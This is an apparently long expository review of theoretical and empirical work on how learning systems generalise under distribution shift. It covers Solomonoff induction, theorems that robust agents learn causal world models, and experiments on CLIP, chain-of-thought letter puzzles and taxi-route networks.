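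Suppose there are only two programs. One is 3 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints ten zeros, then ones forever. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/256, a ratio of 32 to 1. The first ten zeros fit both programs, so the ratio stays the same and the learner gives another zero a probability of 32/33. If a one appears instead, the first program's weight drops to zero and the learner predicts ones with certainty from then on, so it makes only one wrong prediction because of the shift.

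The theory measures surprise by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the learner gave probability p to what happened. The loss is 0 bits for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin flip, and log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, for the surprise here. A learner's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's. The regret of Solomonoff's learner against an n-bit program never exceeds n bits, even over an endless sequence, because the learner's average always includes that program's prediction with a weight of at least 2^(−n).

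The weak point is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has. Their example is *Hamlet*. Someone without a copy needs the whole text to specify the play, a computer with internet access needs only a short download command, and a person who knows the play needs only its title. In their version, every program can consult a store of background information, which might include the entire web. The bias then favours predictors that are easy to reach from the learner's position, an idea they take from Schurz. Their main theorem says that, on any data,

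regret against a rival ≤ information the rival holds about the data + a constant.

The information term counts only what the background lacks. It is roughly the number of bits by which the rival's code would shorten the best description of the data. A program that contains next year's football results has a lot of information about next year's football, while a program that contains a million random digits has none, even though it is just as hard to specify. The paper also proves that no short program can be expected to create such information, even if it uses randomness. To beat the ideal learner, an engineer therefore needs relevant data that the learner lacks.

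### Specialists and generalists

The theorem explains how a specialist can outperform a generalist. Suppose a hospital's own diagnostic program contains 1,000 bits of information about local patients that a general system lacks. The ideal generalist's total disadvantage is then at most about 1,000 bits, which averages 0.1 bits per patient over 10,000 patients and 0.001 bits over a million. Most of the loss may fall on the first patients, but the hospital could avoid it by giving the generalist its records, since the specialist would then have no private information left.

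The specialist's advantage also depends on its knowledge staying relevant. If a new disease makes the local records useless, the specialist's code has little information about the new cases, and the theorem guarantees that the ideal generalist will do at most slightly worse than the specialist. The generalist may still do badly, since the theorem guarantees only that no realistic rival would have done much better. General intelligence is still not necessary for robustness in one field, because a specialist that already contains the right information can do just as well there.

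Some failures call for more information rather than a better learner. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. Ebtekar and colleagues propose asking whether ideal Solomonoff induction, given the same photographs, would make the same mistake. If it would, no improvement in the algorithm will reliably help, and developers should look for the extra knowledge that lets people see the error.

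A general learner also has to decide how much weight to give its past data. After a very long run of zeros, a learner that treats everything it has seen as one sequence becomes almost certain that the next symbol is zero, so it suffers a large loss if the sequence then changes. A learner that starts afresh and uses the history only as background information always keeps some minimum probability for a one, but its guaranteed limit on total regret is multiplied by the number of fresh starts. Frequent restarts are useful when the environment changes often, but they waste experience when it is stable.

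### Is simplicity a good reason?

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the method's predictions depend on the choice of programming language, because it favours sequences that shorter programs can print. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a basic command for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program is shorter, and a learner using that language would expect a one after ten zeros. Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer Python over that language.

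Ebtekar and colleagues largely concede this. They say that any preference can be presented as a preference for simplicity in some language, and they base their case on what is accessible instead. I think that is an improvement, but the theory now gives us reason to think only that nobody with the same information could do much better, not that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's learner succeeds. It succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable pattern, and many other ways of assigning the weights would also let it learn them all eventually. Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2022) attacks a separate argument for simplicity, from the branch of learning theory that studies how many examples a learner needs. It proves a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would justify preferring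 *complex* hypotheses. Louis and Keinath-Esmail (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann left out key elements of the original theory. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes a qualified case for preferring simple families of hypotheses, but not simple individual ones. In the 19-number example, that would not favor either f₁ or f₂, since each belongs to a family of 361.

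### No computer can run it

Solomonoff induction is also incomputable. No computer can calculate its weighted average exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually produce more output or run for ever without producing any more. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a deeper obstacle, which applies to any predictor that a computer can run. A short program with access to the predictor can generate a sequence on which the predictor never does better than a coin flip. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, then writes 0 if that probability is more than half and 1 otherwise. Every learner that anyone could build, narrow or general, therefore fails on some computable pattern.

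Defenders treat the theory as an ideal to approximate. Neth shows that the predictions of two computable approximations may never converge, however much data they share. Sterkenburg adds that any prediction method counts as an approximation given a suitable language, so the advice to approximate the ideal excludes no method. Ebtekar and colleagues mention one approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. It can perform comparably to any program that is both fast and short, but its running time grows exponentially with that program's length. For a 100-bit program, the slowdown would be a factor of roughly 10^30.

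Their bound also covers only log loss, where an uncertain learner can hedge by giving a probability near one half. This limitation matters in medicine and law. A surgeon, for example, must either operate or not. If the learner must guess 0 or 1 each time and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which even the ideal learner is always wrong. On the same sequence, at least one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural because no computable process could generate it. They speculate that a similar bound may hold for other kinds of loss, but they have not proved one.

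## Theorems linking robustness to models of the world

The No Free Lunch theorems show that every learner needs a bias, but they don't establish what a system must learn to be robust. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a doctor, a company setting prices or a computer program.

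The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Deep learning cast doubt on this claim, because networks adapted to many new tasks without built-in causal reasoning, so some other inductive bias might be enough. Earlier theory could not settle the question because it assumed that an agent's knowledge took the form of causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt made no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

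### Causal graphs, interventions and regret

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable also has a table of how likely its values are, given its direct causes. In an invented hospital ward, for example, 25% of patients have an infection that raises the chance of fever from 30% to 90%, so the graph has one arrow, from infection to fever. Altogether 45% of the patients have a fever, and half of those have the infection.

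An intervention changes a variable from outside. If nurses give every patient a drug that brings temperatures down to normal, 25% of the patients still have the infection. Observing a normal temperature is different, because before the drug, a patient without a fever had only about a 5% chance of being infected.

The ward's records cannot show this difference, because a graph with the arrow reversed, from fever to infection, fits them equally well. But the reversed graph predicts that the drug will cut infections to about 5%, so a screening program that relied on that graph would find that almost nobody on the ward needed antibiotics.

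An agent's regret here is the gap between its average result and that of the best possible policy. If that policy gets 70% of diagnoses right and a program gets 65%, the program's regret is 5 percentage points. Richens and Everitt consider agents whose regret stays below a fixed limit under a large class of interventions. The class includes interventions that set a variable to one value or change its values by a fixed rule, such as adding 2 or swapping yes and no. It also includes random mixtures, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise.

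### How decisions reveal the graph

In the proof, an observer tries to work out the graph by watching the agent's decisions. The observer knows which variables exist and how the agent's reward depends on them, but not the arrows or the probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a case with two yes-or-no variables in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*. The ward's fever rates match the numbers in that case.

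Suppose the agent guesses whether a patient has a fever without seeing the patient, and scores a point for each correct guess. If doctors cure every infection, 70% of the patients have no fever, so the best guess is "no fever". If doctors instead give everyone a fever, the best guess is obviously "fever". Now they pick a share q of the patients at random, cure any infections among them, and give everyone else a fever. The agent knows q but not which group a patient is in. Guessing "no fever" is right for 0.7q of the patients, and guessing "fever" is right for the remaining 1 − 0.7q. The two guesses are equally good when

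0.7q = 1 − 0.7q, which gives q = 5/7.

A perfect agent therefore guesses "fever" while q is below 5/7 and "no fever" once q is above it.

The observer doesn't know that the share is 70%, but can find it by varying q and seeing where the guess flips. If the unknown share is p, the guess flips at q = 1/(2p), so a flip at 5/7 means that p is 0.7. The observer can work out the rest from two more mixtures.

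| What happens to a share q of patients | What happens to the others | Guess flips at | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors cure all infections | They get a fever | 5/7 | 70% of uninfected patients have no fever |
| Doctors infect everyone | Their fevers go away | 5/9 | 90% of infected patients have a fever |
| Nothing | They get a fever | 10/11 | 55% of patients on the ordinary ward have no fever |

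Fever is three times as common with the infection as without it, so the arrow runs from infection to fever and cannot also run back. If s is the share of patients with the infection, then 0.7(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.55, which gives s = 0.25. The observer now knows the whole causal model, including how common the infection is, even though the agent guessed only about fevers. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the causes of the agent's reward to the causes of those causes.

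### Exact, approximate and converse results

Under the exact theorem, an observer who knows a perfect agent's decisions under all these interventions can recover the full graph and every probability for all variables that affect the agent's reward, directly or indirectly. This holds in almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, meaning that an environment with randomly chosen probabilities and rewards has zero chance of being an exception. In one exception, a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to change its decision when that variable changes, so an observer can learn nothing about the variable from the agent's decisions.

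The approximate theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret never exceeds δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ. The recovered graph may omit some weak causes, but it contains no false arrows.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions kept its regret within the limit. Even when the limit was 30% of the normal difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But these environments are no bigger than the two-variable ward, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform with hundreds of causes.

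The converse theorem shows that a causal model is also sufficient. Anyone with the correct graph and probabilities can calculate the best policy after any known intervention, for any goal that depends on the same variables. If the probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is proportionally small.

These theorems limit what training data can achieve. A label shift on the ward, such as an outbreak, changes how common the infection is, while a fever drug changes the inputs. To handle both, a screening program must be based on the correct causal direction between infection and fever, but the ward's ordinary records fit either direction. Richens and Everitt conclude that training such a program involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. Ten times as many records from the same ward would not solve this problem, but records from wards where conditions had changed might, as might a correct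 assumption built in by the designers. Broad training data can therefore provide robustness, but it has to cover different conditions, not just more cases.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The exact and approximate theorems apply only if no single policy is best under every distribution. If an agent can observe everything that affects the right decision, one policy is best under every distribution, and the agent can be robust without a causal model. This is true of a pocket calculator and of Marcus's digit-copying network, whose correct output depends only on the input digits. The network's failure on odd numbers therefore had nothing to do with lacking a causal model. The ward's screening program doesn't have all the relevant information, because its input includes the fever but not the infection.

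The robustness requirement is also very strong. A yes-or-no variable allows four simple interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, make it always yes, or make it always no. With 20 such causes there are 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, not counting mixtures of them. No hospital could test a doctor or a program on all of them. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, though less of it. An agent that only has to do well in ordinary conditions may manage with a bad model. For example, a network trained on New York taxi routes gave good directions from a badly distorted map.

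The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has happened. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot learn its effects by making random decisions and watching what happens. To decide well from the start, the doctor must already know how the treatment acts on diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Knowing about the intervention makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that isn't told about it needs at least the same knowledge.

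This reasoning does not apply to the converse theorem, because an agent that has to find out for itself what has changed may need more than a causal model. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents must detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, have the agent assign a probability to each possible shift and update these probabilities with every observation.

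Sometimes observations are not enough to determine which shift has happened. In one of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. This could be because half of the tails are turned into heads, or because all of the tails are turned into heads and half of the original heads into tails. If the coin always landed heads to begin with, the first change would have no effect, while the second would reduce the rate of heads to 50%.

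The observer's method reconstructs a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent need not contain anything that resembles this model. For this reason, the Alignment Forum post calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the theorem to a classic result in economics, which shows that people who choose consistently between gambles act as if they were maximising a numerical score, whether or not they have such a score in mind.

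This distinction hardly matters to a patient as long as the decisions are right, but it matters more to the dispute over how to build robust systems. The theorem supports Marcus's claim that robust systems need detailed knowledge of how the world works, at least where important causes are hidden. It does not support the further claim that engineers must supply this knowledge as explicit symbols, since a network could learn it in training.

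### Decisions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment that determines its reward. Labelling an X-ray meets this condition because the label does not change the patient's lungs. Prescribing a drug violates it, as does driving, since a car that changes lanes affects what other drivers do.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result holds without this assumption, including under mediation, where the decision affects the reward by way of the environment. They also applied it to environments with several agents, where one robust agent can be enough to recover the whole model, and to series of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the situation. The extension is important for medicine and politics, where decisions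 are meant to change the environment.

In the short paper with the two-variable example, an earlier version of this work, Ceriscioli and Mohan require a perfect agent and leave the approximate case for later. The observer must already know which variables are directly connected to the decision. Their method also does not recover the probabilities of the decision's immediate effects, such as how often a drug lowers blood pressure.

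### Retraining after a shift

The theorems above do not require retraining after the shift. When there is time to retrain, a causal model might still help by making retraining faster. Yoshua Bengio and others conjectured that, among all models that fit the original data, the one with the correct arrows adapts fastest, because an intervention changes only a few of its parts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) found that this is true only for some interventions.

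They compared two models of one cause and one effect, each with K possible values. The causal model stores how common each cause is and how likely each effect is given the cause. The "anticausal" model stores how common each effect is and how likely each cause is given the effect. Both fit the original data perfectly, and how quickly each adapts depends mainly on how far its parameters have to move.

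If an intervention changes how common the causes are, only K parameters have to change in the causal model, compared with K² + K in the anticausal model. With 20 possible values (K = 20), that is 20 parameters versus 420. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the squared distance between the old and new parameters is at least K times as large for the anticausal model.

The causal model's advantage can reverse when an intervention sets the effect regardless of its cause. The causal model has a separate table of effects for each of the K causes, and it must move all of them to the new distribution. The anticausal model has only one table of effects to move. Its other tables only have to stop depending on the effect, which takes the same amount of adjustment whatever the new distribution is. If the new distribution is far from the old one, the anticausal model needs less adjustment overall because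 it moves only one table that far.

In simulations with 20 values, the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect, but the causal model was faster on average when changes to the cause and to the effect were equally common. With sparser starting distributions, neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. A system that can keep learning after deployment therefore does not always benefit from modeling the correct causal direction.

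### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that can reach many different goals. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

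A goal is a series of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several such series. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest series. The failure rate d is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.5, the agent being tested must reach it at least 40% of the time.

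The observer again learns from the point at which a choice flips. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed with some unknown probability. The observer gives the robot the goal of making 100 attempts and succeeding either at most k times or more than k times, and the robot has to commit to one of these options with its first action. When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet, but "at most k" becomes better as k rises. If the robot switches at about k = 30, the door must open on about 30% of attempts.

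Richens and colleagues proved that the error in a transition probability P recovered in this way is never more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

When P = 0.5 and n = 51, there is time for 25 attempts, because the opening commitment takes one step and each attempt takes two. For a perfect agent, d = 0 and the largest possible error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If d = 0.5, the largest possible error rises only to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, and raising n to 101 brings it back to 0.1. An agent that does half as well as possible on long tasks must therefore encode a good deal of information about its environment.

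The bound is weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. So a competent agent could not know about a danger that occurs once in a hundred attempts, and such dangers matter a great deal for reliability.

The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A robot would choose the left door over the right one whether they opened 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that observing a perfect agent of this kind cannot put any limit on a transition probability. The actual probabilities matter for longer goals because the agent has to compare the chances of whole series of steps. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, single decisions are enough because the mixed interventions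 supply those comparisons.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after the shortest training and 0.034 after the longest. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for them. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices but doesn't show that agents without an explicit model would acquire one.

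The transition probabilities in this environment never change, so the theorem is about generality of goals, not distribution shift. Richens and colleagues show that robustness to shift requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose two features of the environment change together at every step because one causes the other. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each combination, and these probabilities usually fit either causal direction. But it also has to know which feature is the cause to cope with an intervention on one of them.

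An agent can therefore perform perfectly on every goal in an unchanging world and still fail when the world changes. If general intelligence means the ability to reach many goals, this is a formal counterexample to the claim that general intelligence implies robustness. It does not refute the claim for definitions that require an agent to adapt to new environments, such as Legg and Hutter's.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

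The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a constant loop of sensing and acting, without any internal representation of the world. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that later work largely supported this view, since developers have trained agents without explicit models to do a wide range of tasks.

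Their theorem contradicts Brooks only in part. It rules out an agent that can reach many distant goals but whose behaviour contains no information about how the environment works. It does not show that the agent consults a model or that engineers have to build one. (An older result, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, has a reputation for proving that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. But the "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every state.)

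Constant sensing can also replace much knowledge. A thermostat keeps a room warm in weather it has never encountered, without any model of the weather, because it continually measures the temperature and corrects its errors. This works well when results come quickly and mistakes do little harm, but a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney gets feedback too late to correct the error. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, agents will have to learn as they go, and can learn only as fast as they can interact with the world.

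### From causes to general intelligence

Richens and Everitt call causal world models "a necessary ingredient for robust and general AI". Their theorem requires a robust system to model only the causes of the outcome in question, so it does not prove that the system must be generally intelligent. Whether it must be depends largely on how many causes there are.

A closed task can involve only a few causes. A machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones by colour has to deal with ripeness, variety, lighting and the state of its camera. A narrow system could model all of these without modelling anything else.

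In medicine the list of causes is much longer. Whether a patient recovers depends on biology, on whether the patient understands the instructions, can afford the drug and has someone at home to help, and perhaps on whether a factory abroad has stopped making the drug. The result of an election may depend on prices, wars, court rulings, scandals, and what voters believe about each of them. A system that stayed robust when any of these causes changed would need a causal model of a large part of society. By the converse theorem, the same model would let it work out good decisions for many other goals. Robustness in such a field would require much of the knowledge that people associate with general intelligence.

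No one has proved this last step, which is an inference from the theorems. It also conflates broad knowledge with the ability to learn. An enormous fixed table of causes and probabilities would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no intelligence under Chollet's definition because it could not acquire new skills. The knowledge also does not have to be in one system. The theorem concerns only the decisions produced, so one of Drexler's collections of narrow services could meet its requirements if the services exchanged the right information.

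Users may also need much less robustness than the theorem assumes. A program that recommends drug doses might have to cope with older patients and a new brand of blood test, but not with a war. It could pass unusual cases to a doctor, if it could recognise them. The theorem would then give no reason to expect the program to contain a model of society.

The theorems may not cover the changes that make open-ended fields hardest. Richens and Everitt assume a fixed list of variables and exclude shifts that add new ones or change the agent's goal. A new disease, political party or kind of legal right may not be on anyone's list. To cope with one, a system would have to notice that its list was incomplete and work out where the new cause belonged. That looks more like general intelligence than anything the theorems require, but the theorems do not show whether a narrower method could also do it.

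## Experiments that control what a model has seen

A model that handles a case that looks unusual may have a general ability, or its training data may have contained many cases of the same kind. Tests on a commercial model rarely distinguish between these explanations, because its developers seldom publish the training data. Researchers can distinguish between them by removing one kind of case from the data, training a model on the rest, and testing it on what they removed.

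### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first image model to make large gains on several tests of distribution shift where years of work had brought little improvement. It learned from 400 million web images and the text that came with them. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, another does the same for each text, and training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text match and less similar when they don't. To classify a picture, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest one. On a newly collected set of photographs, CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet collection lost about 12.

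Many researchers suspected that CLIP was robust because it learned from language. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes, including language, the method of matching images to text, and the size of the training set. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with the ordinary labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts). Earlier work had ruled out size by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the variety of the images. Language had helped only indirectly,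 by letting developers use web images that nobody had labelled.

Varied training data could help a model recognize sketches of dogs in two ways. The model might learn something from enough photographs of dogs that also applies to sketches, or the web images it trains on might already include sketches of dogs. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined that pruned dataset and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. None was a copy of a test image, but they shared the test images' style. They call this domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain the kind of case that the test treats as unseen.

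To remove it, they started with 200 million web images and sorted 19,000 of them by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They used these to train automatic sorters, which they set strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted as photographs or as renditions were correctly labeled. They discarded most of the images as too doubtful, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, since in several of them at least 5% of the images were the wrong kind. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size.

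| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, such as sketches, when its training data contained none. CLIP's success on sketches had therefore come largely from training on them.

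The photographs-only model still did better on renditions than guessing, which would have scored around 1% or less with hundreds of possible answers. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. The photographs-only model was as robust as the others to unusual photographs, such as household objects seen from odd angles. Training on a broad range of photographs had therefore made it more robust, but mostly to changes within photography.

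Models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy whether they trained on 4 million images or 57 million, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger training sets. This is a reasonable guess, but the original CLIP's training set was seven times the size of their largest, and they tested only one size of network.

### When variety helps

Training only on photographs is an extreme case, because nothing in the training data teaches the model that style is irrelevant. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) added images in other styles to the photographs and tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of objects.

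| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other objects on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

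Adding paintings, clip art and the other non-sketch styles to the training data closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of irrelevant objects raised this to 70%. This is evidence that the model can combine a known object with a known style, and that this ability came from varied data rather than a change to the learning method.

The third row is odder because seeing some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch must show one of the objects that appeared as sketches in training. The improvement in the fourth row supports this explanation, because none of those objects were available answers there.

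Training on varied styles barely helped models recognise very rough doodles of objects they had seen only in other styles. A model that had seen doodles of some objects recognised new doodles of those objects 50.7% of the time, but the figure was only 1.7% for objects it had seen in every style except doodles. When Kempf and colleagues removed all mentions of style from the captions, in case these had taught the model to treat doodles separately, accuracy fell to 0.7%. Doodles activated a more separate set of units in the network than other styles did, so what the model had learned about cats from photographs and paintings helped little with doodled cats. A very diverse training set can therefore still leave gaps, and knowing that it is diverse does not show where they are.

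### Two operations on letters

Language models are harder to test this way because their training data include much of what people have written. Many now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether this reasoning carries over to new problems or only repeats patterns from training. They trained models from scratch on artificial puzzles, so they knew every example the models had seen.

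The puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. Operation 1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. Operation 2 moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four ordered pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, which applies operation 2 twice. In training, the model had practised operation 2 both as a first step and as a second step. It solved every test problem of the kinds it had trained on, but only 0.01% of those with the new pair. With that pair, ABCD should become BCDA and then CDAB. The model always got the intermediate string right, even when its final answer was wrong.

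Another model was trained only on operation 1 followed by operation 2, and tested on the reverse order. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, an error that checking only the answers would have missed. The model had evidently applied the operations in the order it was trained on, which gives the same result, since ABCD becomes OPQN either way.

Small changes in length or wording also led to errors. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with the same number of steps failed when that number changed. Stray symbols in a question also lowered accuracy, especially among the letters or the names of the operations rather than in the surrounding instructions.

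The hardest of these tests was unfair. The model trained only on operation 1 and then had to perform operation 2, although nothing in its training revealed what operation 2 was. No learner could pass except by luck, just as three examples could not settle where a rule sends 0. The test on a new pair of familiar operations is much better evidence. Even there, accuracy recovered quickly in a further round of training once about 0.015% of the data came from the new kind of problem. The model probably had most of the necessary skill already and lacked only training that required it in that combination.

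Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound on a model's error on new data, which is the sum of its training error, a term that grows with the difference between the training and new distributions, and a small allowance for chance. A large difference doesn't prove that the model will fail, because the actual error can be much lower than the bound. For example, the version of Marcus's digit-copying network that applies the same connections at every position would copy odd numbers perfectly, even though its training data contained none.

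### Taxi routes and detours

Unlike letter puzzles, whose rules are arbitrary, a city has a layout that a model could learn and then use on new journeys. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. For new pairs of start and destination, a network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

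Then the researchers added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to carry on from the new position.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

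The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, no more than about a third of such rides would include one. About a third of the rides failed, so the first network apparently recovered from hardly any detours.

Its near-perfect score on ordinary routes had hidden this weakness because making a legal turn requires little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 where players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using the board state, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, since columns fill up only near the end. A more demanding test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. A network that tracks its location should allow the same continuations after both.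 The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 50%.

The network learned more from random walks because they reach places that a sensible driver would avoid. There were also far more of them, 91 million against 2.9 million shortest routes, but ten times as much data of nearly the same kind as the shortest routes did not help. Vafa and colleagues trained a third network on 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths. It handled detours no better than the network trained on shortest routes, and its success rate fell to 52% when the chance of a detour was 1%. In the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games likewise failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games played almost perfectly.

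Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers, and they concluded that the network had not learned the layout of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and found that it had learned the layout. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity almost perfectly. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

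The network's errors came from losing track of where it was on the map, mostly after many moves, when the destination was still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for its true position, its success rate on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

The original conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections from it, and it never passed the detour test. They judged that training data most influences how well a network represents the city, though the network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to a network substantially improved its results on the taxi task, while making the layers wider hardly helped.

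Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a model of its environment. The random-walk network shows that the converse can fail in practice. It had learned a good map but still made illegal turns because it misidentified its position on the map. A medical model might likewise have learned the right treatment for every stage of a disease but misidentify the stage a patient has reached.

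A network can also pass a test of generalisation without learning anything general. In experiments on puzzles that combine a few abstract rules, much like the ARC tests, several standard kinds of network failed on unfamiliar combinations. A network with structure designed for the purpose scored almost perfectly on one of two tasks, but its final layer, which the researchers had made easy to inspect, did not contain the reusable parts that make up the puzzles. Its success came from the built-in structure and was specific to that task. This counts against the claim that robustness within one field requires general intelligence, at least for a field as small as a single puzzle. It also makes a high score on such a puzzle poor evidence of general ability.

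### Small models and frontier models

All of these networks are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and most were trained only on their task. The letter models, for example, were never trained on English sentences. A person seeing the letter puzzles for the first time already has years of experience with instructions, alphabets and games, and a frontier language model has something comparable from its training. The failures of networks without that background may therefore be weak evidence about how systems with it would perform.

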